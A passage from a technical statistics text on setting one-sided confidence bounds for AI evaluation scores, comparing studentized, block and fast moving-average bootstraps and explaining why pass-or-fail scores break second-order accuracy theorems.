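3. Subtract $\bar s$ from the resample's average and divide by the resample's standard error. Call the result $T^*$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and find the 5th percentile of $T^*$, which is negative.
5. The 95% upper bound is $\bar s$ minus this percentile times the standard error from step 1.

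The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the population, so $T^*$ has the same expansion as $T$ with the sample skewness $\hat\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$. The sample skewness typically differs from the true skewness by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The correction contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so the corrections for $T$ and $T^*$ differ only by an amount of order $1/n$.

A percentile interval uses the resampled averages directly, without dividing each one's error by its own standard error. It therefore reflects the skewness of the average but not the relationship between the average and its standard error. The basic bootstrap uses the same resampled errors but reverses their direction, so if the resampled averages extend further above the score than below it, the interval extends further below. For a right-skewed average, this does worse than the normal interval, even though it is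 the logical way to turn the distribution of an error into an interval. The table gives the leading-order results for 100 scores with skewness 2, assuming that the bootstrap estimates the skewness correctly.

| Method | Standard errors added for the 95% upper bound | Upper bound misses | Lower bound misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.65 | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Basic bootstrap | 1.59 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
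| Percentile bootstrap | 1.70 | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Studentized bootstrap | 1.86 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

In practice, the studentized bootstrap is less accurate than the last row implies, because a small sample often contains too few extreme scores to show the full skewness. It still does much better than the other methods in simulations. For exponential data, Hesterberg estimates that it needs about 101 scores to bring the miss rate on each side within 10% of its target. A t interval with a skewness adjustment needs about 220, and every first-order method needs at least 2,235.

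The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval is another second-order method, with one-sided error also of order $1/n$. It adjusts which percentiles the percentile method uses, based on an estimate of the skewness. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) reports simulations with exponential data, including samples of 10 to 20. BCa's coverage was clearly too low, about as bad as that of Student's t, while the ordinary studentized bootstrap fell only slightly short. Two methods with the same error rate can therefore perform very differently at the sample sizes an evaluator has.

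### One-sided and two-sided errors

In every row of the table, the two miss rates add up to 10%, so all four methods have 90% two-sided coverage to leading order. The skewness correction depends on $x$ only through $x^2$ and the symmetric normal curve, so it has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Skewness therefore moves misses from one side to the other without changing their total, and the remaining error in two-sided coverage is of order $1/n$. For exponential scores and $n=100$, the 95% normal interval still has about 94% two-sided coverage, even though it lies entirely below the true mean more than three times as often as entirely above it.

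Studentizing therefore helps most with one-sided bounds, where it reduces the error from order $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. Most of the simulations described so far measured two-sided coverage, which could hide a serious error in the upper bound that a safety threshold depends on.

A two-sided interval can have an even better rate. The symmetric studentized bootstrap takes the 95th percentile of the absolute value of $T^*$ and extends the interval equally far on both sides. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) explains that the coverage error of this interval is of order $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ for simpler two-sided intervals. This rate does not apply to the upper end alone, which is what matters for a safety threshold. A symmetric interval cannot correct for skewness, so the error of its upper end is still of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the damage example, the upper end of a symmetric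 90% interval would still miss about 7% of the time.

### Dependent trials

The argument applies almost unchanged to independent clusters of equal size. The number of clusters replaces $n$, and the relevant skewness is that of the cluster averages. The bootstrap draws whole clusters and divides each resample's error by that resample's clustered standard error. Taking many samples per prompt does not remove the skewness if a few prompts cause most of the damage, because the differences between prompts remain in the cluster averages.

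A single run of dependent trials is harder, because the standard error now comes from an estimate of the long-run variance. Lahiri (2010), in *Edgeworth expansions for studentized statistics under weak dependence*, derives the expansion for this case. To leading order it has the form

$$P(T\le x)\approx\Phi(x)+\Big[\delta\,x+\frac{q(x)}{\sqrt n}\Big]\phi(x),$$

where $q(x)$ describes the skewness and $\delta$ is the relative bias of the standard error, for example $-0.05$ if it is typically 5% too small. Noise in the estimated variance adds a further term of order $\ell/n$, where $\ell$ is the block length.

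The bias term is an error in the interval's width. It contains $x$ rather than $x^2$, so it has opposite signs on the two sides. If the standard error is too small, the true value falls beyond each end of the interval too often, and the two errors do not cancel.

This bias can be larger than the effect of skewness. For 1,000 trials with first-order dependence and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, the block length that minimizes the mean squared error of the variance estimate is about 14. At that length, the straight-line weights of the moving-block bootstrap and the Newey-West formula make the estimated variance about 9.5% too small and the standard error about 5% too small. That alone raises the miss rate of a nominal 5% bound to about 5.9%. Skewness of 2 in 1,000 independent scores would raise it to 5.7%.

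With straight-line weights, the bias is of order $1/\ell$. If the block length $\ell$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, the bias shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the skewness term, so it becomes relatively more important as the number of trials grows. Lahiri concludes that normal intervals can have very poor coverage under dependence unless the evaluator chooses weights that keep the bias small. Longer blocks also help. With straight-line weights, the best block length grows as $n^{1/2}$ for the normal approximation, but as $n^{1/3}$ for estimating the variance itself.

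A plain block bootstrap has the same problem. Lee and Lai prove that its one-sided bound has an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, mainly because of the variance bias.

### The theorem of Götze and Künsch

The main positive result is in Götze and Künsch (1996), *Second-order correctness of the blockwise bootstrap for stationary observations*. They prove that the block bootstrap is second-order accurate for a studentized statistic if the variance estimator is appropriate. They also adapt the BCa interval to dependent data. According to Bühlmann, the difference between the distributions of $T$ and $T^*$ can come close to order $n^{-2/3}$ when the block length is proportional to $n^{1/3}$.

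To achieve this, the evaluator has to studentize both the observed score and each resampled score, but with different variance formulas. For the observed run, the estimate needs weights that stay close to 1 at short distances:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1-c\,\frac{k^2}{\ell^2}\Big)\hat\gamma_k,$$

where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the estimated covariance of trials $k$ steps apart and $c$ is a positive constant. The bias of this estimate is of order $1/\ell^2$ instead of $1/\ell$. In the example with 1,000 trials and blocks of 14, setting $c=0.5$ reduces the shortfall in the variance from 9.5% to about 1%.

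The resampled run consists of $b$ blocks that the computer drew independently, so its variance comes from the spread of the block sums:

$$\hat\sigma^{*2}=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\frac1\ell\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{block }j}(s_i^*-\bar s^*)\Big)^2.$$

Here $s_i^*$ are the resampled scores and $\bar s^*$ is their average. This formula matches the way the computer generated the resample, in which only trials in the same block are dependent, so there is no need to estimate how far dependence extends across the boundaries between blocks.

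The need for a separate formula is clearest when the original trials are uncorrelated. *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) uses this case to illustrate how blocking distorts dependence. The ordinary variance of single scores is right for the original run but not for the resamples. In any finite run, some neighbouring scores are similar by chance, and drawing whole blocks reproduces these coincidences in every resample as if they were real correlations. With 1,000 independent trials and blocks of 10, the variance of the resampled average typically differs from the single-score formula by about 11%. Dividing by the wrong standard error makes the spread of $T^*$ wrong by an amount of order $\sqrt{\ell/n}$, which is larger than the skewness correction that the bootstrap is supposed to capture.

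Götze and Künsch's rate can improve to nearly $n^{-3/4}$, but only with a variance estimate that is sometimes negative and so has no square root. Other resampling methods also depend on the variance estimator. *A Higher-Order Correct Fast Moving-Average Bootstrap for Dependent Data* (La Vecchia, Moor and Scaillet, 2020) proves higher-order accuracy for a method that resamples smoothed scores, but warns that each long-run variance estimator has its own bias.

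### Removing the bias with a second bootstrap

Lee and Lai offer an alternative for scores whose standard error has no convenient formula. Their method draws blocks of length $\ell$ as usual, then draws shorter blocks from within them. No second-level block crosses a join between first-level blocks, so the artificial neighbours created at those joins do not distort the second step.

The second-level blocks should be half as long as the first-level blocks. With first-level blocks of length $\ell$, the first bootstrap's variance estimate has a bias proportional to $1/\ell$. With second-level blocks of length $k$, the second bootstrap's estimate has a bias proportional to $1/k$, so the two estimates differ by an amount proportional to $1/k-1/\ell$, which equals $1/\ell$ when $k=\ell/2$. The observed difference between the estimates is then as large as the first estimate's unobserved bias, and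 the evaluator can use it to cancel that bias.

There are two ways to do this. One is to studentize, using the second-level resamples to compute each $\hat\sigma^*$. The other is coverage calibration, which finds the nominal level at which the second-level bounds have the desired coverage of the first-level score, and uses that level for the final bound. Both reduce the coverage error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-2/3}$, but 1,000 resamples at each level require a million recomputations of the score.

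### What the proofs assume

The theorems for dependent runs assume a stationary process with a positive long-run variance and a score that is a smooth function of averages. They also require three main conditions.

First, very large scores must be rare enough that many moments (expected values of powers of the score) are finite. Lee and Lai assume slightly more than 35 finite moments. For Lahiri's expansion up to order $1/n$, slightly more than 12 are enough if the blocks grow no faster than $n^{1/3}$. All moments are finite for any score on a bounded scale, but they might not be for completion times or costs if a few runs can take far longer or cost far more than the rest.

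Second, dependence between trials must fade exponentially as the gap between them grows. For any event that depends only on trials up to some point and any event that depends only on trials at least $j$ steps later, the probability that both occur must differ from the product of their probabilities by at most a constant times $e^{-Cj}$, for some positive $C$. First-order dependence usually satisfies this condition, but trials might not if an agent's early notes affect everything it does later.

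Third, the scores must satisfy Cramér's condition, which requires their distribution to be smooth enough for a continuous correction to describe it. For independent scores $X$, it is

$$\limsup_{|t|\to\infty}\big|E\,e^{itX}\big|<1.$$

The expression $e^{itX}$ wraps the number line around a circle, more tightly as $t$ grows. If the scores have a continuous component, they spread around the circle and their average position stays away from its edge. If the scores can take only equally spaced values, there are arbitrarily large values of $t$ that put them all on the same point, and the condition fails. This excludes pass-or-fail scores and whole marks from 1 to 10. The version for dependent trials also requires the sum of nearby scores to vary smoothly even when everything except the randomness of one trial is known.

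These conditions are sufficient for the proofs, but the bootstrap may work well without them. A bounded, continuous score such as a classifier's estimated probability of harm can plausibly meet all three.

### Rates and actual sample sizes

A rate describes how the error shrinks as $n$ grows, but not how large it is at any given $n$. Suppose one method has an error of $1/\sqrt n$ and another has an error of $4/n^{2/3}$. The second has the better rate but is less accurate below 4,096 trials. Theorems rarely provide constants like the 4 in this example. With strong dependence, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of blocks than to the number of trials.

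Bühlmann warns that second-order methods may not help in finite samples and that there is no easy way to tell from the data when they do. Härdle, Horowitz and Kreiss (2001), in *Bootstrap methods for time series*, note that the bootstrap's errors tend to shrink more slowly as the sample grows with ordered data than with random samples.

Lee and Lai simulated 1,000 series for each of three types of dependence, with 500 or 1,000 values per series, and compared the plain block bootstrap with four corrected versions. For series of 500 values whose volatility depended on the previous value, the plain bootstrap's 95% upper bound for the variance was above the true variance 90.2% of the time. Both versions of their double bootstrap raised this coverage to about 94%.

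All five methods performed similarly for the mean. This is weak evidence about evaluation scores, because all the simulated series were symmetric, so the mean had no skewness to correct. A better test would use skewed scores and count separately the intervals that fall entirely above the true mean and those that fall entirely below it.

For the lag-1 autocorrelation, the version based on Götze and Künsch was sometimes worse than the uncorrected block bootstrap. In one type of series with 500 values, its bound should have been above the true autocorrelation 5% of the time but was above it only 2.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the uncorrected block bootstrap.

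### Fixed-smoothing critical values

The t multiplier for a few large groups of consecutive trials and the larger multiplier for Newey-West intervals both come from fixed-smoothing theory. In standard theory, the number of blocks grows with the length of the run, so the variance estimate becomes exact in the limit and the normal multiplier applies. In fixed-smoothing theory, the number of blocks, or the fraction of the run each block covers, stays constant, so the variance estimate remains noisy no matter how long the run is.

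For normally distributed series, Zhang and Shao prove that the remaining error is of order $1/n$, and its leading part comes from correlation between neighbouring groups. They also propose a Gaussian dependent bootstrap, which simulates normally distributed series using covariances estimated from the run, and show that it reduces the error further.

Neither method captures skewness. Normal distributions have no skewness, and Zhang and Shao conjecture that the one-sided error for non-normal series is of order $1/\sqrt n$. A fixed-smoothing interval is therefore attractive for a symmetric score, or when two-sided coverage is the main concern. It protects less when a safety bound depends on a long right tail. Its multiplier is larger than 1.645, so a fixed-smoothing bound can still cover more often than a normal bound, but the extra width does not depend on how skewed the scores are.

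### The studentized cheap bootstrap

When a score has no formula for its standard error, as when the evaluator refits a ranking model on every resample, the studentized bootstrap usually estimates the standard error by resampling each resample many times, which takes a lot of computation. A method from He and colleagues uses very few of these inner resamples, such as five. With 1,000 outer resamples, this takes about 6,000 recomputations of the score, compared with about a million for 1,000 inner resamples.

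A standard error from five resamples is very noisy, but it is equally noisy for the observed score and for every outer resample. In large samples, the studentized statistic follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. The outer bootstrap estimates the right multiplier, including the correction for skewness. He and colleagues prove that one-sided bounds have an error of order $1/n$ and symmetric two-sided intervals an error of order $1/n^2$, the same rates as with a full inner bootstrap. Using only five resamples makes the bound looser, since the multiplier for a 95% bound approaches 2.02 instead of 1.645.

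The proof assumes independent observations. An observation can contain several numbers, so a prompt and all its answers can count as one observation if the prompts are independent and the number of answers per prompt is fixed. In that case, $n$ is the number of prompts. The proof does not cover blocks from a single run, where using fewer inner resamples would save computation but would leave the bias that Lee and Lai's half-length blocks remove.

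## Resampling smoothed moments

The studentized cheap bootstrap still recomputes the score thousands of times, and its proof covers only independent observations. La Vecchia and colleagues developed the fast moving-average bootstrap for a single run of dependent trials, and it computes the estimate only once. It replaces each trial's contribution to the estimate with a weighted sum of the contributions around it, then resamples these sums as if they were independent.

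### Moment indicators and kernels

A moment indicator is a function of one trial and a candidate value for the unknown quantity. Its expected value is zero only if the candidate is the true value. For an average score with candidate mean $\mu$, the indicator of trial $t$ is

$$g_t(\mu)=s_t-\mu.$$

The estimate is the $\mu$ at which the indicators average to zero, which is the ordinary average score.

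Quantities that are harder to estimate also have indicators. METR, for example, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes with 50% probability. Suppose the probability of success on a task of length $d$ is $p=1/(1+e^{-b(h-\log d)})$, where $h$ is the logarithm of the horizon and $b$ describes how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. With $y=1$ for a success and $y=0$ for a failure, the two indicators are $y-p$ and $(y-p)\log d$. Fitting the curve means finding the $h$ and $b$ at which both indicators average to zero.

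Apart from a constant factor, the smoothed indicator of trial $t$ is

$$u_t(\mu)=\sum_{s}k\Big(\frac{s}{B}\Big)\,g_{t-s}(\mu).$$

The kernel $k$ sets how much weight a neighbour gets at each distance, and the bandwidth $B$ sets how far the weights reach. The rectangular kernel gives equal weight to all trials within a fixed distance and none to the rest. The smoothed indicator is then a plain sum over a window of $\ell$ consecutive trials centred on trial $t$, with fewer trials near the ends of the run.

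### The algorithm for an average score

With a rectangular kernel and a run of $n$ trials, the method works as follows.

1. Compute the estimate $\hat\mu$ and subtract it from every score.
2. Replace each difference with the sum of the differences in its window. Call these sums $u_1,\dots,u_n$.
3. Draw $n$ of the sums at random, with replacement.
4. Add up the drawn sums and divide by the square root of the sum of their squares. Call the result $S^*$.
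5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $S^*$.
6. The 95% interval contains every $\mu$ for which $(\hat\mu-\mu)/\mathrm{SE}$ lies between those percentiles, where

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{n}u_t^2.$$

Step 4 studentizes each resample with its own standard error. Step 6 inverts the statistic. For an average, this means multiplying each percentile by the standard error and subtracting the result from the estimate. Strictly, $\hat\mu$ is the value at which the smoothed indicators sum to zero. Fewer windows contain the first and last trials, so those trials count slightly less than the others, but the difference from the ordinary average is negligible when the run is long.

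The sums can be drawn independently because each one already contains the dependence between neighbouring trials, which would be lost if single scores were drawn independently. Squaring a full window's sum and dividing by $\ell$ gives, on average, the long-run variance with the same linearly declining weights on the covariances as in the moving-block bootstrap.

For the twelve scores in the earlier example, a window of three gives a standard error of 0.170. The moving-block bootstrap gave 0.171 and the Newey-West formula 0.173.

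The two resampling methods draw from almost the same sums, since every full window is also one of the overlapping blocks. They differ mainly in how many they draw. The moving-block bootstrap draws $n/\ell$ blocks, enough to make up one run of $n$ trials. The fast method draws $n$ sums, so the standard deviation of its resampled averages is too small by a factor of $\sqrt\ell$ (0.098 instead of 0.170 in the example). A percentile interval based on these averages would be much too narrow. Studentizing removes this error because the spread of the averages and their standard errors are too small by the same factor.

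### The theorem and the bandwidth

La Vecchia and colleagues state their main theorem for the difference between two distributions: that of $S^*$ and that of the observed studentized statistic. In the revised version of 2022, the largest difference between them at any point is at most

$$o(n^{-1/2})+O(B^{-q})+O(B/n).$$

The first term stands for errors that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. The second comes from bias in the estimated standard error, and the third from noise in it. The method is second-order accurate only if the second and third terms also shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

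The exponent $q$ depends on how flat the covariance weights are at short distances. These weights measure how much the kernel overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For the rectangular kernel, the overlap shrinks linearly with the shift, which gives $q=1$. The theorem would then require the bandwidth to grow both faster and slower than $n^{1/2}$, so it can't establish second-order accuracy for this kernel.

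La Vecchia and colleagues prefer a kernel whose overlap produces quadratic spectral weights. These weights start out flat, with $q=2$, the highest value possible for weights that never give a negative variance estimate. The bandwidth must then grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and slower than $n^{1/2}$. They suggest $n^{1/3}$, which makes both error terms of order $n^{-2/3}$. The bandwidth that minimizes the mean squared error of the variance estimate grows as $n^{1/5}$, which is too slow.

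The better weights reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. In the earlier example with 1,000 trials and blocks of 14, straight-line weights made the variance about 9.5% too small, while quadratic spectral weights with the same amount of noise make it about 6% too small. An evaluator can reduce the bias further by using different weights for the observed standard error and keeping the original kernel for the resamples. This resembles Götze and Künsch's use of two variance formulas.

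The theorem also requires slightly more than 24 finite moments, dependence that fades exponentially, and a version of Cramér's condition, which pass-or-fail scores do not meet.

### One-sided bounds

La Vecchia and colleagues say their method improves on the normal approximation because it gets the third moment right. The third moment determines skewness, and its accuracy would matter most for one-sided bounds. For an average, however, drawing $n$ sums does not reproduce the right skewness.

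Suppose the scores are independent with skewness $\gamma$. The sum of $\ell$ scores has skewness $\gamma/\sqrt\ell$, so an average of $n$ independently drawn sums has skewness $\gamma/\sqrt{n\ell}$, whereas the observed average has skewness $\gamma/\sqrt n$. Studentizing corrects the scale of the resamples but not their skewness, so the bootstrap makes only $1/\sqrt\ell$ of the necessary skewness correction.

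In the earlier example of an agent that causes costly damage, the normal 95% upper bound added 1.65 standard errors instead of 1.86 and missed 7.2% of the time. With windows of seven, the fast bootstrap would add about 1.73 and miss about 6.4% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the window grows with the length of the run, the bootstrap's skewness correction becomes negligible compared with the true one, and an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ remains. Drawing $n/\ell$ sums instead of $n$ would restore the right skewness. With a rectangular kernel, the resamples would then be nearly the same as those of Götze and Künsch's block bootstrap, including the separate standard error for each resample. Their block bootstrap is the safer choice for a one-sided bound on an average.

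### Two-sided regions

For two-sided inference, La Vecchia and colleagues use the square of the studentized statistic, or its equivalent for several parameters. For an average, this gives an interval centered on the estimate. Analysts usually set its width by comparing the squared statistic with a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

The expansion for the squared statistic has no term of order $1/\sqrt n$, because skewness does not affect two-sided coverage to this order. The error of the chi-squared cut-off consists only of the bias term $B^{-q}$ and the noise term $B/n$. The theorem for the bootstrap has the same two terms, so it does not establish a better rate for the bootstrap region than for the ordinary chi-squared region.

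The bootstrap also fails to reproduce the noise in the observed standard error. Overlapping windows from one run provide much less information about the variance than $n$ independent draws, so the standard error is more stable in the resamples than in the data. The corresponding term in the bootstrap's expansion is therefore of order $1/n$ instead of $B/n$. With 200 trials and windows of 20, the multiplier should be about 2.13 to account for this noise, but the bootstrap would give about 1.96 if the window sums are roughly normal. A fixed-smoothing multiplier corrects for the noise without resampling.

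### When the speed matters

Most bootstraps refit the model on every resample. The fast method computes the indicators once, at the estimate, and resamples them. La Vecchia and colleagues estimate that this is at least a thousand times faster, except for simple linear models with few parameters. The speedup is this large because a bootstrap usually needs about a thousand refits.

An average is one of the exceptions, because recomputing it takes almost no time. The moving-block bootstrap can even be faster here, because once the computer has stored the sum of every block, each resample takes only $n/\ell$ draws, compared with $n$ for the fast method.

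The gain would matter most for fitted ability models, which estimate abilities and question difficulties together by numerical optimisation. If one fit takes a minute, 1,000 refits take almost 17 hours. A two-parameter time-horizon curve takes a fraction of a second to fit, so the gain matters only if the evaluator bootstraps many such curves. However, the theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, so it does not cover an ability model that adds a difficulty parameter for every new question.

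Data for these models also tend to come in clusters rather than in one ordered sequence, and clustered data don't need smoothing. The evaluator can add up the indicators within each prompt or task and resample the totals, which preserves the dependence within clusters and still avoids refitting. Hu and Kalbfleisch had already proposed resampling indicators for independent data, and La Vecchia and colleagues extend the idea to dependent data.

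With several parameters, inverting the statistic gives a joint region for all of them, and an evaluator who wants an interval for only one has to reduce it. Fixing the other parameters at their estimates is one way to do this, but it can make the interval far too narrow. In an analysis of Unilever's daily trading volume in 2005, one parameter measured how strongly a day's volume affected the next day's expected volume. Its 95% interval was 0.30 to 0.37 with the other two parameters fixed. When La Vecchia and colleagues averaged over them instead, the interval was −0.31 to 0.75, about 16 times as wide.

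For a time horizon, fixing the slope $b$ would also leave out the uncertainty about how quickly success falls with task length. A safer method uses the best-fitting $b$ at each candidate horizon and keeps the horizon if that fit falls within the joint region. The resulting interval is conservative. In large samples with two parameters, it is about 25% wider than necessary and has about 98.6% coverage. The method also requires a new optimisation for each candidate horizon, which reduces the time saved.

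The joint region can also have holes or consist of separate pieces. La Vecchia and colleagues suggest replacing the squared statistic with a cubic approximation, which keeps the theorem's accuracy and usually gives a region in one piece. A quadratic approximation always gives an ellipse but may lose the higher-order accuracy.

### Kernel and tapered block bootstraps

The tapered block bootstrap and the kernel block bootstrap weight neighbouring trials similarly. The kernel method, by Parente and Smith, resamples kernel-weighted sums and allows weights that extend beyond any fixed block. Quadratic spectral weights extend this way, so a tapered block can't produce them exactly.

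Both methods refit the model on every resample, and neither has a proof of second-order accuracy. La Vecchia and colleagues say their proof does not carry over directly to the kernel block bootstrap, whose higher-order accuracy remains a conjecture. The moving-block bootstrap also requires refitting, but Götze and Künsch proved that it is second-order accurate. Older fast bootstraps avoid refitting by approximating the estimate linearly, but the approximation error prevents second-order accuracy.

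For an average, smoothing the scores is the same as smoothing the moment indicators, and refitting takes almost no time. These methods then differ in practice only in the weights, the number of draws and whether the evaluator studentizes.

### Simulations with waiting times

La Vecchia and colleagues tested the method on simulated waiting times between events, such as trades in a stock. In their model, each waiting time is an exponential random variable multiplied by an expected waiting time that depends on earlier ones. The data are therefore both skewed and dependent.

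The comparison includes regions based on the squared smoothed statistic and Wald regions, which extend the interval of an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error to several parameters. The cut-off for each statistic comes from either the chi-squared distribution or a bootstrap, which is the fast bootstrap for the smoothed statistic and a moving-block bootstrap for the Wald statistic.

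Each simulated series has 250 or 500 waiting times. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% regions at a bandwidth of 3. The three-parameter model also lets the expected waiting time depend on its own previous value, so the theorem does not quite cover it.

| Region | 2 parameters, 250 times | 2 parameters, 500 times | 3 parameters, 250 times | 3 parameters, 500 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, chi-squared cut-off | 90% | 91% | 79% | 83% |
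| Wald, moving-block cut-off | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Smoothed statistic, chi-squared cut-off | 93% | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| Smoothed statistic, fast bootstrap cut-off | 94% | 96% | 93% | 95% |

Most of the improvement over the Wald region comes from the smoothed statistic, which raises coverage by 3 to 12 percentage points even with the chi-squared cut-off. The bootstrap adds only 1 or 2 more points, or 1 to 3 at a bandwidth of 5. For an average score, the squared smoothed statistic and the Wald statistic are identical, so this larger part of the improvement would disappear.

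The moving-block regions cover too often, but La Vecchia and colleagues applied moving blocks to the Wald statistic and their own bootstrap to the smoothed one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the resampling method. With three parameters and 250 waiting times, the quadratic approximation performed worse than the full statistic, with 87% coverage compared with 93%.

These simulations suggest that the fast bootstrap is a moderately better way to set the size of a joint region when the data are continuous and skewed and refitting takes a lot of computation. Among evaluation data, agent completion times most resemble the simulated data. The simulations do not cover plain averages, pass-or-fail scores, or one-sided bounds, where the number of draws matters most.

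## Pass-or-fail scores and the accuracy theorems

Graders score most evaluation trials as 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The second-order theorems for the block bootstrap and the fast bootstrap do not cover such scores, because the theorems assume Cramér's condition, which pass-or-fail scores violate whether or not the trials are independent.

### Why whole-number scores fail Cramér's condition

If a trial passes with probability $p$, its characteristic function is

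$$E\,e^{itX}=1-p+p\,e^{it}.$$

For $p=0.5$, the modulus of the characteristic function falls from 1 at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=\pi$, then rises back to 1 at $t=2\pi$. For every $p$, the modulus equals 1 at every multiple of $2\pi$, because $e^{it}=1$ there. Pass-or-fail scores therefore violate Cramér's condition, which requires the modulus to stay below 1 at high frequencies.

Dependence between trials doesn't change this, because the number of passes in a run, $S_n$, is still a whole number, so $e^{2\pi i S_n}=1$ in every possible run. Fernando and Liverani (2018) point out in *Edgeworth expansions for weakly dependent random variables* that, for this reason, two of their four main conditions cannot hold for whole-number data. The version of the condition for dependent trials also fails. Once everything except the randomness of one trial is known, the sum of nearby pass-or-fail scores can take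 at most two values, which differ by 1, so the modulus at $2\pi$ is again 1.

Scores that can take only equally spaced values are called lattice data. Judge grades from 1 to 5 are lattice data, and so is the average of three judges' grades, which changes in steps of one third. Log-probabilities, costs and completion times need not be lattice data. Even a score that is usually zero can meet the condition. If 90% of runs cause no damage and the rest cause a continuously varying amount, the modulus of the characteristic function approaches 0.9 at high frequencies, which is below 1.

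Scores with a few unequally spaced values are an intermediate case. They can be non-lattice, but any score with finitely many values fails Cramér's condition, because some very high frequencies bring all its values almost to the same point on the circle. Cauvin (2022), in *Edgeworth expansion for Bernoulli weighted mean*, treats the condition as equivalent to being non-lattice when each trial has a single score, which counts too many scores as satisfying it. If the trials are independent, the first skewness correction still holds for a non-lattice score, as Fernando and Liverani note.

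The fast bootstrap's smoothing of neighbouring trials does not by itself remove the problem. La Vecchia and colleagues show that the average of the smoothed scores is a weighted average of the original ones. Trials in the middle of the run all get the same weight, so their total still moves in equal steps. The smaller weights near the two ends can blur the steps a little, but the theorem requires the unsmoothed scores to meet the condition.

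### Jumps in coverage

For lattice data, the Edgeworth expansion needs an extra term. Decrouez and Hall (2013), in *Normal approximation and smoothness for sums of means of lattice-valued random variables*, give it for an average divided by its true standard error. Adapted to the studentized pass rate $T$ of independent trials, the expansion becomes

$$P(T\le x)\approx\Phi(x)+\frac{\phi(x)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}\Big[(1-2p)\,\frac{2x^2+1}{6}+\psi\Big].$$

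The first part of the bracket is the skewness correction. The second, $\psi$, is a rounding term between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ that depends on where $x$ falls between two possible counts. As $n$ or $p$ changes, $\psi$ moves steadily and then jumps by 1. Both parts shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, so rounding is as large an obstacle to second-order accuracy as skewness is.

For a 95% one-sided bound, the skewness part is about 1.07 when $p$ is close to 0, twice the largest possible rounding part, and falls to zero at $p=0.5$. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also note that skewness can be the larger error in one-sided intervals. In two-sided intervals, the skewness errors at the two ends largely cancel, so rounding is the larger error.

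Brown and colleagues computed the exact coverage of the two-sided 95% normal interval for independent trials. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage can also fall when trials are added. At a true rate of 50%, it is 95.1% with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40.

The largest jumps in coverage occur at low rates. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. The extra trial raises the expected count from 2.955 to 2.960. When exactly one event occurs, the interval's upper limit is a count of 2.958, which is above the first value but below the second. Exactly one event occurs in about 15% of experiments, and the extra trial makes the interval miss the true rate in all of them.

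Textbooks often allow the normal interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that this rule gives little protection. Even as the number of trials grows without limit, the interval's coverage at some pass rates that satisfy the rule is at most 87.5% with a threshold of 5, or 92.6% with a threshold of 10.

Better intervals for independent trials, such as Wilson's, correct the general shortfall in coverage, but the coverage of any interval that depends only on the data still oscillates noticeably. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compare the normal interval with four alternatives using asymptotic expansions of their coverage. So higher-order theory is still possible for a single binomial count, provided it includes the oscillation.

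### An example with 500 trials

Suppose a model produces a harmful output in 1% of independent trials, and an evaluator runs 500 trials to compute a 95% upper bound on the rate. If $k$ harmful outputs occur, the normal bound, expressed as a count, is

$$k+1.645\sqrt{k(1-k/500)}.$$

The expected number of harmful outputs is 5. With $k=2$ harmful outputs, the bound is 4.3, or a rate of 0.86%, which is below the true rate, while $k=3$ gives 5.8, or 1.17%, which is above it. The bound is therefore too low whenever two or fewer harmful outputs occur. The probabilities of zero, one and two are 0.7%, 3.3% and 8.4%, so the bound falls below the true rate in 12.3% of experiments instead of 5%.

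The skewness correction alone predicts about 10%, because the skewness divided by $\sqrt n$ is 0.440, and $0.440\times1.069\times0.103$ adds 4.9 points to the intended 5%. The rounding term adds only 0.3 points, because the cut-off between a miss and a hit lies at a count of 2.44, near the midpoint between 2 and 3. Smaller terms in the expansion supply the remaining two points or so. They are this large because the expected count is only five.

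At other sample sizes, rounding matters much more:

| Trials | Counts at which the bound misses | Actual miss rate | Prediction from skewness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 432 | 0–1 | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| 433 | 0–2 | 19.2% | 10.2% |
| 500 | 0–2 | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| 584 | 0–2 | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 585 | 0–3 | 16.4% | 9.5% |

With 500 trials, no sensible rule based on the count alone can miss exactly 5% of the time. A rule that misses only at counts of 0 and 1 has a miss rate of 4.0%, and one that also misses at 2 has a miss rate of 12.3%.

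A bootstrap cannot reproduce these jumps because resampled counts centre on the observed count, which is a whole number, while real counts centre on $np$, which need not be. To place the jumps correctly, the evaluator would have to know $np$ to within a fraction of one event, but the data determine it only to within about $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$ events, or 2.2 in this example.

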